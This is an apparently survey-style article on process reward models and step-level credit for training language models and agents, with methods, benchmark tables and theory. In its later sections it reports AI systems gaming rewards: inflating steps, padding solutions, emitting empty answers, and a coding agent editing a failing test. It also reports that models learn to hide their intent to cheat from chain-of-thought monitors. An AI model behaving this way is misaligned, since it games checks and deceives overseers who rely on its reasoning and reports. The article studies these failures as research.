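Rollouts can create a preference between two equally good steps. Xiong and colleagues use eight continuations per prefix and keep a pair if the logarithms of the two estimated success rates differ by more than 0.4, which means that one rate is more than about 1.5 times the other. Suppose that two steps on a hard problem each have a true success rate of 10%, and that each estimate is simply the share of continuations that succeed. The pair would pass this threshold about 64% of the time, and the choice of preferred step would be random. On an easy problem, a pair with eight and six successes would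 fail the threshold even if the difference were real. For the two hardest tests, the researchers generated the continuations with the larger model being trained instead of the small model they otherwise used.

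## Do step labels help agents that act over many turns?

A trainer can make rollout labels for written solutions less noisy by sampling more continuations. This is harder with agents, because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone to let the agent try repeatedly from the same point.

### What changes when steps are actions

A language model can resume a mathematics solution from any line, because the text so far contains everything the next line depends on. An agent's actions also change things outside its text. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that a trainer cannot reverse. Rollout labels are impractical in such tasks because the trainer cannot return to an earlier step and resume from it.

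Even in a sandbox, the trainer has to restore the environment as well as the text. To test step 3 of the expense task, where the agent selected the flights paid for in March instead of those taken in March, the trainer has to feed the model its log up to step 2 and also reset the expense sheet if it still contains the wrong total from the first attempt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for working out which actions caused an outcome, asks researchers to state whether they restored the text or the environment.

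The log may also leave out what decided the outcome. Suppose an agent looks up prices on one of two websites, using each in half of its runs, and succeeds every time. Perhaps the first site always works and the second is down half the time, but the agent happened to use the second only when it was up. The logs would look the same if the sites' roles were reversed. Zhang proves more generally that, without restoring the hidden state or making further assumptions, a trainer sometimes cannot tell whether an action helped or hurt.

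The feedback an agent receives between steps depends partly on luck. A trainer who judges each action by its result can therefore penalise a sensible search that returned nothing because a server was slow, or reward a careless one that returned the right page.

Agents' trajectories are also long. Zhang puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns, often with 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If a run fails because of one bad tool call at turn 3, GRPO penalizes dozens of correct later actions as much as the bad call.

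### Pairs of whole runs and pairs of steps

Two methods from 2024 used preference pairs to train agents. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization) first trains an agent to imitate expert runs, then lets it attempt the tasks itself. It pairs each failed run with a successful one on the same task and trains on the pairs with DPO. In the expense task, the loss would lower the probability of both opening the correct folder and selecting the wrong flights.

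IPR (iterative step-level process refinement) builds preference pairs that start at a particular step. The agent acts from a point in an expert's run, and IPR samples continuations to estimate how well the agent's action and the expert's action lead to success. If the agent's action scores clearly lower, IPR pairs the agent's continuation from that point with the expert's. The correct actions before that point become shared context, as in Step-DPO.

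IPR needs an environment that can restart from the middle of a task. It also uses many more rollouts than ETO, so a simple comparison of the two cannot show how much of any difference in performance comes from locating the error rather than from the extra sampling.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization, 2025) gets a step-level signal from ordinary rollouts. When several attempts at a task pass through the same state, such as the same room with the same objects in view, GiGPO compares what happened after each attempt's next action. It adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole run.

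The comparison uses discounted returns, which make a success worth less the longer it takes. Suppose three attempts reach the same kitchen and the discount factor is 0.95 per step. The first opens the fridge and succeeds four steps later, the second opens a drawer and succeeds ten steps later, and the third leaves the room and fails.

| Action in the kitchen | Discounted return | Return minus the mean |
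|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.95⁴ = 0.81 | +0.34 |
| Open a drawer | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | +0.13 |
| Leave the room | 0 | −0.47 |

GiGPO does not need anyone to label individual actions. It uses the same outcome labels as GRPO but compares them among actions taken from the same state. It adds nothing where no two attempts share a state. If every attempt fails, all the returns are zero, so the comparison provides no training signal.

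Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, compared GRPO and GiGPO using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, training tasks and number of rollouts per update, so extra rollouts cannot explain GiGPO's higher scores. They trained each method three times on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. GiGPO completed 86.3% of tasks in rooms seen during training, compared with 66.3% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product matching a description, the figures were 66.1% and 59.1%.

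### Scoring each action with another model

A PRM can score an agent's action even when no other attempt reached the same state. AgentPRM (2025) estimates the chance of success after each turn and how much the latest action changed it. According to Zhang, AgentPRM learns these predictions by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. The trainer therefore doesn't have to restart the environment at every step. Web-Shepherd (2025) instead learns from annotated runs of agents browsing the web. Both were designed mainly to check or guide an agent's actions.

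Fan, Zheng and colleagues' method, DM-PRM, uses step scores in training without first training a PRM. It sends the log of each run to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and asks whether each step made progress. The score becomes

step credit = (probability of progress − mean for the task) / standard deviation for the task

with a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation. If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.25, a step with a probability of 0.8 gets +1.6 and one with 0.05 gets −1.4. The trainer adds this credit, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the advantage from the outcome. The credit still distinguishes steps when every attempt fails, as happened in 9 of the 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of the 16 WebShop groups in the first round of training.

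The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after training.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

Step scores helped GRPO much more than they helped GiGPO, probably because GiGPO already had some step-level information. But on tasks where the agent had to find and move two objects in familiar rooms, adding step scores to GiGPO reduced success from 81.1% to 67.8%.

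In WebShop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Training on these scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The researchers therefore compared each WebShop action only with actions of the same kind, such as one purchase with another.

They also tested whether any step-level signal would work. A simple rule gave a score of 0 to actions that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to all others. After 60 rounds of training, the agent trained with the rule completed 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% for GRPO with Jev's scores. So a step-level signal can be worse than none if it measures the wrong thing. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

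### Agents that diagnose their own failures

A per-step critique is a step label with a reason attached. Knowing the reason lets a trainer treat a harmless miscount differently from a misunderstanding of the task. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, published in October, use such critiques to decide how much to penalise each step:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the agent's runs and their outcomes. For each error, it records the step, the type of error and an exact quotation from the step.
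2. A program rejects errors whose quotations do not appear in the step. The agent then learns to write the remaining diagnoses itself.
3. During reinforcement learning, the agent diagnoses its own finished runs, and the program checks the quotations again.
4. A statistical model compares successful and failed attempts at the same tasks. It gives each type of error a price from 0 to 1 according to how strongly that error is associated with failure.
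5. The trainer calculates a total penalty for the run and divides it among the faulty steps in proportion to their prices.

The total penalty is

penalty = λ × sum over error types of (price × number of errors of that type / number of steps)

where λ sets the strength and the sum cannot exceed 1. Suppose the agent diagnoses two errors in the five-step expense task. The miscounted invoices have a price of 0.1 and the wrong flights a price of 1. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (0.1/5 + 1/5) = 0.11. Step 3, where the agent chose the wrong flights, gets 0.10 of this, and the miscount gets 0.01.

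A failed run can therefore produce a useful signal even if every other attempt failed. On ALFWorld, FAULT produced usable differences in 95% of groups, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. It also penalised steps in about 62% of successful runs, but still scored those runs above failed ones.

The quotation check is a weak safeguard because it confirms only that the quoted words appear in the step, not that they are a mistake. It accepted 95.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 14,484 error claims. The penalties are also based on correlations, so if agents tend to repeat actions after they have already gone wrong, repetition will get a large penalty even where an earlier decision caused the failure.

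Zhu and colleagues tested where the penalties fell by having another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, mark the decisive error in 300 failed runs. FAULT put its heaviest penalty on exactly that step in 82 runs (27%), compared with 21 runs (7%) for GiGPO. The researchers also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, allowing an error of one step. This measure gives a run 1 if the marked step has the heaviest penalty, 1/2 if it has the second heaviest, and so on, then averages the scores across runs. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266.

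These figures measure agreement with a judge model, and even human annotators often disagree about agents' errors. The judge was not told which method had assigned the penalties, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that taught the agent to diagnose errors. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of the reference position 48% of the time, below the researchers' target of 60%.

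The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO and GiGPO started from the same diagnosis-trained model as FAULT. SEED, another recent method, used its own teacher data and learned from skills described after each run. The WebShop score gives credit for partial matches, and the search score counts exact answers to questions.

| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | WebShop exact purchases | Search questions |
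|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 68.0% | 46.5% |
| SEED | 84.3% | 86.2 | 74.2% | 44.4% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 71.5% | 43.8% |

FAULT did best on ALFWorld but worst on the search questions. On WebShop, it led on the score that rewards partial matches, which only FAULT was trained on, but SEED made more purchases that matched exactly.

### Why later steps attract the blame

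An agent's mistake changes the situation for every later step. A wrong click that opens an irrelevant page may look harmless, while the failed searches and error messages that follow are obvious. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. A method that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of the later steps as the mistake.

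GiGPO's heaviest penalties also usually fell several steps after the error the judge had marked. Discounting may partly explain this. Suppose a failed attempt shares one state with a success that was 20 steps from the goal, and a later state with a success that was two steps away. With a discount of 0.95, the successful returns at those states are 0.36 and 0.90. If each comparison includes only the failed attempt and one success, the failed attempt gets −0.18 at the earlier state and −0.45 at the later one, even if the agent made the wrong decision at the earlier state.

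SOAP, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, tries to trace such late signals back to their source. It needs a collection of failed runs, but no marks on the faulty steps to build its scoring system. A language model reads each step and represents it as a vector, a long list of numbers. SOAP finds the main directions in which these vectors point and selects a band of them. Most steps are ordinary, so a step that fits these directions poorly gets a high error score:

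error score = 1 / (mean squared projection onto the selected directions + a small constant)

SOAP then adjusts the scores using attention, the weights that show how much the model draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one:

final score = error score + γ × weighted average error score of later steps

The weights in the average are the attention that each later step gives to the step in question. Suppose choosing the wrong flights has an error score of 3, adding them up has 1, and the final error message has 4. If both later steps give equal attention to the choice of flights, the average of their scores is 2.5. With γ = 0.6, the score for the choice of flights rises from 3 to 4.5. The error message stays at 4 because nothing follows it, so SOAP selects the choice of flights.

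On Who&When runs from automatically assembled teams of agents, this adjustment raised SOAP's accuracy at finding the exact step from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the longer runs from a hand-built team, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5%. The choice of directions mattered more. Using all the directions instead of the selected band gave an accuracy of 12.2% on the runs from automatically assembled teams.

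The researchers chose the band, the attention layers and γ using runs with labelled errors, which made up about a fifth of each dataset. That was about 25 runs in the first dataset. SOAP therefore needs far fewer step labels than a trained locator, but it still needs some to find its best settings.

### Step scores from two versions of a model

Oh and colleagues' method, Progress Advantage, needs neither failed runs nor step labels. It scores an action by comparing the probabilities a model gives it before and after reinforcement learning, using the same log ratio as the implicit step scores for written solutions. In a written solution, the ratios add up to the reward for the whole attempt. They must be interpreted differently when an agent's environment responds unpredictably, because part of the outcome then depends on luck that the model's probabilities do not capture. Oh and colleagues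 prove that if training has reached its optimum, the ratio still gives the advantage of an action in the state where the agent took it. They acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check this condition for a published model.

Oh and colleagues tested the method by using its scores to choose among eight attempts at each task. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 62.1% of tasks, compared with 54.7% when the attempt was chosen at random. A perfect chooser would have reached 67.5%. The 14-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues' checker trained on mathematics, reached 54.9%. This suggests that mathematical step labels transfer poorly to agents, but it doesn't show how well ThinkPRM would do if trained on labels from these tasks. Oh and colleagues also report better results than a 7-billion-parameter AgentPRM trained specifically for one of the tasks.

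The choice of earlier model matters. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, selection with the exact model that training started from found a successful run every time out of 128 attempts. Selection with a related base model beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Developers often do not release the exact starting model, so outsiders may have to use a less suitable one.

### Comparison with trained locators

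AgenTracer is an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to find decisive errors. Its developers created many labelled failures for this training by correcting steps in failed runs and replaying them, and by inserting faults into other runs. Progress Advantage was not trained for the task, but it came close to AgenTracer's accuracy on the hand-built team's runs in Who&When.

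In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another locator on successful runs and 1,496 failed runs with labelled errors. The table shows how often each method found the exact error step in Who&When. The SOAP and ErrorProbe figures come from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, and the others from Jin and colleagues.

| Method | Step labels used | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built team |
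|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| ErrorProbe, a prompted judge | None | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| CHIEF, a prompted judge | None | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| AgenTracer | Replayed and inserted errors | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 1,496 failed runs | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | For choosing settings only | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP's small lead over ReCast does not show that labels are unnecessary. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on only half of the runs, about 63 and 29, and chose its settings on other runs from the same benchmark, whereas ReCast learned from a different dataset. The two research groups also got different results for StepFinder, another trained locator, on the automatically assembled teams (15.9% and 22.9%).

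Labels are more useful when they come from the same kind of runs as the test. On Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on about 5,000 labelled runs and tested it on 1,251 others. It found the exact step in 91.4% of those runs, compared with 63.6% for the best prompted judge. A developer who repeatedly debugs the same agent may gain a lot from labelling its failures. However, a locator trained this way could be learning patterns specific to one benchmark.

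None of these locator tests involved retraining the failing agent. Locating errors more accurately should help a trainer penalize the right step, but it is not itself evidence that the agent will complete more tasks.

### Labels, rollouts or a stronger judge?

The ALFWorld experiments help separate the possible sources of improvement. Every row of the table except the last uses the same 4-billion-parameter model.

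| Change in training | Success rate | What could explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, after first learning to write diagnoses | 49.3% → 71.6% | The stronger model's critiques |
| GiGPO instead of GRPO, both after learning diagnoses | 71.6% → 80.6% | Comparing outcomes from shared states |
| FAULT's penalties on particular steps instead of whole runs | 77.6% → 91.0% | Location of the penalty and other changes |
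| FAULT's penalty strength varied instead of constant | 79.1% → 91.0% | Timing of the penalties |
| GRPO with Jev's step scores, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 66.3% → 90.0% | An outside model's judgement of each step |

GRPO gained 22 points from first training the agent to write diagnoses, even though no diagnosis yet affected the rewards. Much of the advantage over ordinary GRPO therefore came from training on the text of GPT-5.6 Sol's critiques. This initial training also used runs that ordinary GRPO did not have.

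FAULT scored about 10 points higher than GiGPO from the same starting model, but this gain depended on how the penalties changed over time. The full method raises their strength to a peak and then lowers it to zero. With constant strength, FAULT reached 79.1%, slightly below GiGPO. The evidence also doesn't show that the agent has to keep improving at diagnosis. With constant penalties, a version with a fixed diagnoser reached 82.8%, higher than the version whose diagnoser kept learning.

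The comparison with penalties spread over whole runs comes closest to isolating the effect of locating the error, since both versions use diagnoses. But the whole-run version was an earlier design with a different penalty scale, and part of its penalty-setting failed during training, so the 13-point difference is not a clean estimate of that effect.

DM-PRM provides stronger evidence on this point. It added no rollouts, and the trained agents finished tasks sooner, so a full ALFWorld run used over a third fewer environment steps than one with GRPO. Jev was given the outcome of each attempt, but its credits did more than repeat that outcome, since nearly all their variation was between steps of the same attempt. The improvement still depended on a capable judge, as the failure of the simple rule shows.

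Step-level penalties may also matter more on longer tasks. FAULT led GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, where agents had up to 30 steps, and by 5.0 points on the WebShop score, where they had up to 15. It trailed by 2.7 points on the search questions, where they had at most four. The tasks differ in other ways too, but in a four-step run, even a penalty on the whole attempt covers few steps besides the mistake.

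## What unwanted behaviour can step labels teach?

A policy trained on step scores learns whatever raises those scores, which does not always improve its work. The WebShop agent, for example, learned to browse more and buy less. Mathematical reasoners have learned stranger ways to collect step rewards.

### Splitting the work into small steps

VPPO rewards the correct prefix of a failed solution and recognises steps by the markers "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The policy writes these markers, so it controls where each step ends. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct prefix, the policy began to split its work into smaller and smaller steps.

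Suppose the faulty step of a failed solution has 60 tokens, and the first 40 are correct. The PRM rejects the whole step, so all 60 tokens get the penalty, which was −0.4 in the earlier example with one success in four. If the policy writes the same mathematics but adds a new step marker after the 40th token, those 40 tokens join the correct prefix and get about +0.1 instead.

In one example from the paper, the model has to find a − b from facts about three linear functions. The policy trained on whole prefixes takes 26 numbered steps to reach the answer, 5. It uses one step to write 3a + 1 = 0, the next to solve it, and the last only to give the final answer. A policy trained on shortened prefixes reaches the same answer in four steps.

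If the problem has 50 tokens, VPPO's cut leaves the last 50 tokens of the prefix unrewarded, so the 40 tokens that would have gained a reward from the extra marker all keep their −0.4. Some earlier tokens do gain a reward, but the model wrote them before it added the marker, so their reward doesn't encourage splitting.

Step inflation made the solutions long-winded but reduced accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.4% with whole prefixes, a percentage point less than with shortened ones but still more than with GRPO. Cutting a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and cutting a tenth of the response gave 34.5%. Liu and colleagues do not expect one cut length to suit every task. A policy could still gain by splitting a faulty step if it contains more correct text than the cut removes.

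### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. If the rewards are step scores, a model can raise this sum by padding its solution. Suppose a PRM gives +0.9 to each true line of the fraction solution, −0.8 to line 5, which is false, and −0.5 to line 6. The failed solution totals 2.3, and a correct six-line solution totals 5.4. If the model begins the failed solution with ten harmless lines such as "Let us read the problem again", each scoring +0.9, its total rises to 11.3, more than twice that of the correct solution.

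Padding the failed solution does not change its lowest score, which stays at −0.8, while the correct solution's lowest score is +0.9. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the minimum instead of the sum. The worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as credit, and every later step gets zero.

| Line | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
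|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +2.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +0.9 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

To get this result from existing training code, the researchers rescale the scores before adding them up:

new score of a step = its score × exp(−its score / T) / (sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps)

A smaller T gives the worst step more weight. With the paper's value, T = 0.1, line 5's new score is −0.76, line 6's is −0.02 and the others are almost zero. The total, −0.79, is close to the minimum.

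Using the minimum removes the reward for padding, but it penalises lines 1 to 4 as heavily as line 5, much as GRPO does with an outcome label. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one. PRM scores used this way act rather like an outcome label, but they don't require an answer key.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. The PRM scored planning steps higher than attempts at the solution, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything, a problem similar to padding. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for outcome labels alone, and it needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH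 problems.

But the 49.3% comes from the best checkpoint. Later in training, around update 270, the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These answers contain no false step, and the PRM processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that nothing will follow. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way.

In another of their experiments, the policy learned the reverse of step inflation. It wrote each solution as one very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to judge. To calculate advantages, the researchers had first subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts once for every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. If two solutions each have a total score of 0.8 and the average is 0.1, a one-step solution is left with 0.7 and a six-step solution with 0.2. Spreading the subtraction over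 tokens instead of steps removed this incentive.

The best remedy was to check the final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. With these outcome labels, training remained stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. This was five points higher than with outcome labels on every problem, though a single competition test accounted for 4.5 of those points. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar effect in a half-billion-parameter model. Trained on process rewards alone, the model wrote overlong chains of reasoning that often contradicted themselves, and it scored 0.22 for valid reasoning. Giving the outcome reward a tenth of the weight raised that score to 0.60.

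Answer checks can also miss unwanted behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run on another model, the policy started to produce long, repetitive solutions, which the program accepted because they still ended with the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive solutions as failures hardly helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

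### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its R1 reasoning model. According to the summary of the company's report in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The other reasons were that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy learns to exploit its scores, and that it needs a pipeline for retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report itself, adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

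In mathematics, defining a step is now mostly a practical matter. Liu and colleagues asked the policy to number its steps, which also let it inflate their count. For agents, each action and its result form a natural step.

Stronger models have made steps easier to judge. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers accepted 96% of the step judgements made by OpenAI's o1, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4o. Cheaper automatic labels remain unreliable. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on such labels scored very poorly at locating errors on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's PRM, which had large-scale process supervision, achieved the best overall result.

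Reward hacking is the objection that has been answered least well. Cheng and colleagues also concluded that it is inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward, and using the minimum only delayed it. Liu and colleagues avoided retraining by keeping their PRM fixed, and running it made each update take only about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO. But these experiments trained models of at most 8 billion parameters for no more than about 1,000 updates. DeepSeek was concerned about much larger training runs, where a policy has more time to learn to exploit a weakness in the PRM.

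### Leaving mistakes unfixed

The first-error convention can discourage a model from correcting itself. Suppose the failed fraction solution continues for two more lines:

7. Check: 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5, so line 5 should be 5x = 6x − 14.
8. So x = 14.

The solution is now correct, and line 7 is what a trainer would want after a mistake. The table shows how three labelling schemes treat that line.

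| Line | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues, phase 2 | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. The false equation | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 6. x = 7 | Incorrect | No label | Incorrect |
| 7. The check and repair | Incorrect | No label | Correct |
| 8. x = 14 | Incorrect | No label | Correct |

If a PRM learns to mark every step after an error as incorrect, a policy trained on its scores gets no reward for writing line 7. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score has the same effect. Line 5 sets the solution's score at −0.8, and the lines after it get zero whether or not they repair the mistake. This rule stops padding, but it also removes the reward for recovery unless the trainer adds an outcome reward.

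VPPO has less of this problem because it uses the PRM only when the final answer is wrong. A solution that recovers and ends correctly gets full credit for every step, including the false line 5. But a model that repairs one mistake and then makes another still gets no credit for the repair.

Yang and colleagues label steps by two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct. They had o1 apply both rules to long solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million labelled examples.

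One test of whether existing process reward models (PRMs) had trouble with recovery used two sets of solutions with right final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected. The Qwen team's PRM judged 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones correct. For the PRM released with Math-Shepherd, the figures were 79% and 27%.

The new PRM was 81.6% accurate at choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of five other PRMs. Its lead over their average grew with the length of the reasoning.

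| Test | Average steps per solution | Average words of reconsideration, such as "rethink" | Lead over the average of other PRMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 points |
| MATH | 13.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 points |
| OlympiadBench | 17.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 12.0 | 8.0 points |

Much of this lead may come from the training data, since the other PRMs had learned mainly from shorter solutions. A fairer test compared the PRM with one trained on the same solutions, but with the labels cut off at the first error. The full labels added 0.2 to 2.2 points on MATH and one or two correct answers on the 30 AIME problems. But the two PRMs scored about the same on MATH when the one with shortened labels was trained on extra solutions to equalize the number of step labels. Labels after the first error seem to be about as useful as those before it, and including them seems to help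 mainly by providing more labels per solution.

Rollout labels work especially poorly for self-correcting models, because a false step gets a good label whenever the completer recovers from it. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same solutions with two different completers, the labels matched on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. Labelling nearly a million steps this way took about 23,000 GPU hours, and the resulting PRM was worse at picking answers than one trained on o1's labels for the same solutions.

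*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a judge to correct this mistake. The judge reads the step and the reasoning that follows it. If the later reasoning fixes a flaw that began in the step, the judge marks the step incorrect, even when the final answer is right.

Yang and colleagues tested their PRM only as a checker and as a guide for search, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on its scores would recover from more mistakes. If the scores are summed, their labels could create a new form of padding. For example, if an error scores −0.8 and its correction scores +0.9, a policy gains 0.1 each time it deliberately makes and fixes a mistake.

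### Hiding the reasoning instead of changing the behaviour

Researchers first recommended process supervision partly for safety. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that it directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome label rewards any method that works. Step labels can also remove the incentive to tamper with the outcome. Suppose a coding agent that has to make a failing test pass writes "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test", then edits the test file, and the test passes. An outcome label would reward this, but a person judging each action would mark the edit as wrong regardless of the test result.

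This argument requires step labels that do not depend on the outcome, which rules out rollout labels. Once the agent has edited the test file, every continuation passes the test, so a rollout label would give the edit a perfect score. Cheng and colleagues' remedy of checking some outcomes also restores part of the incentive to tamper, though a program that compares numbers is harder to tamper with than an editable test file.

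The unwanted behaviour a step label can teach also depends on whether the label applies to the action or to the reasoning before it. Many current models write a chain of thought, a long stretch of private reasoning, before they act or answer.

| What the grader scores | How the agent can avoid a penalty |
|---|---|
| The test result | Fix the bug, or edit the test |
| The edit to the test file | Leave the test alone, or disguise the edit |
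| The sentence about changing the test | Leave the test alone, or leave out the sentence |

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for stating its intention to cheat can teach it to hide the intention and continue cheating. Leaving out the statement is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, and it makes the cheating harder to detect.

OpenAI relies on the chain of thought to monitor its models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. During training and before release, the company tests how well monitors can detect such behaviour. It also aims not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

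In some training runs, OpenAI accidentally let language-model graders see the chain of thought of recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined OpenAI's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI's evidence made Redwood less worried about these particular incidents, but Redwood still expects that enough grading would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

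A trainer can label an agent's steps by showing the grader only the actions and their results, not the agent's private reasoning. Training will still change the reasoning, because the advantage usually applies to every token the model wrote, including the reasoning before a penalised action. But the agent cannot improve its score by rewording its reasoning unless the new wording leads to a different action.

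In mathematics, the separation is not as clean, because the reasoning is itself the work. Penalising a false equation is less risky than penalising a stated intention, since the model usually has to correct the equation to get the right answer. But when the answer does not depend on the written steps, as in some tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, the model could learn to write more acceptable steps without changing how it reaches its answer. The trainer can instead label only the worked solution that the model presents to the user, but this leaves mistakes in the private reasoning unlabelled.

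The risk also depends on how the trainer uses the labels. Yang and colleagues' PRM scores the kind of long, self-correcting reasoning that monitors read. Using it to choose among finished solutions doesn't change how the model writes later ones. If a trainer used the same scores as rewards, the model would learn to write reasoning that the PRM scores highly.

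## Does theory say that step labels are needed?

In most of the experiments so far, step labels came with something else, such as a stronger judge, extra rollouts or different solutions. A mathematical model can hold these fixed and vary only the label. But theorists' results seem to conflict. One proof shows that first-error labels save exponentially many attempts, while another shows that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels.

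### Ten choices and one correct path

Suppose a task requires ten left-or-right choices in a row, and only one path leads to the correct answer. A learner that guesses at random succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. With H choices, the chance of success is 1 in 2^H.

An outcome label on a failed attempt rules out only one path. If a task has 10 two-way choices and one correct path, even a learner that never repeats a path needs about 512 attempts on average to find it. With 20 choices, it needs more than 500,000.

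A first-error label at choice 4 shows that the first three choices were right and the fourth was wrong. The learner can keep the first three, switch the fourth, and try again. It fails once for each wrong original guess, which is five times on average and at most ten.

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for VPPO, their method of rewarding correct prefixes. Ignoring constant factors, the expected number of attempts needed to learn the path is

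outcome labels only: at least 2^H / (ηH)

with the prefix reward: at most (H / (ηα)) × log(H / ε)

Here η is the learning rate and α is the prefix reward. The policy has learned the path once it succeeds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half.

In the proof, the learner multiplies the probability of each choice by exp(η × its reward) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With outcome labels, failures earn no reward, so the policy doesn't change until its first success. If H is 10 and η is 1, the first success takes 1,024 attempts on average. It raises the chance of a right choice at each point from 50% to 73%, and the chance of completing the path from 0.1% to 4.4%. The next success takes only about 23 more attempts. After five successes, the policy completes the path more than 90% of the time, and about 97% of the attempts up to then went into finding the first success.

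With the prefix reward, the policy can learn from failed attempts. Half of its early attempts make the right first choice, and rewarding them makes that choice more likely. Once the policy reliably gets the first choice right, about half of its attempts also get the second one right. It learns the choices one after another, so the total number of attempts needed grows only slightly faster than H.

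The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the policy starts by guessing. A trained language model usually does much better. If it makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, it gets ten choices in a row right in 60% of attempts, and 200 in a row in about one attempt in 29,000. The difficulty still grows exponentially with the number of choices, but it becomes serious only on much longer tasks.

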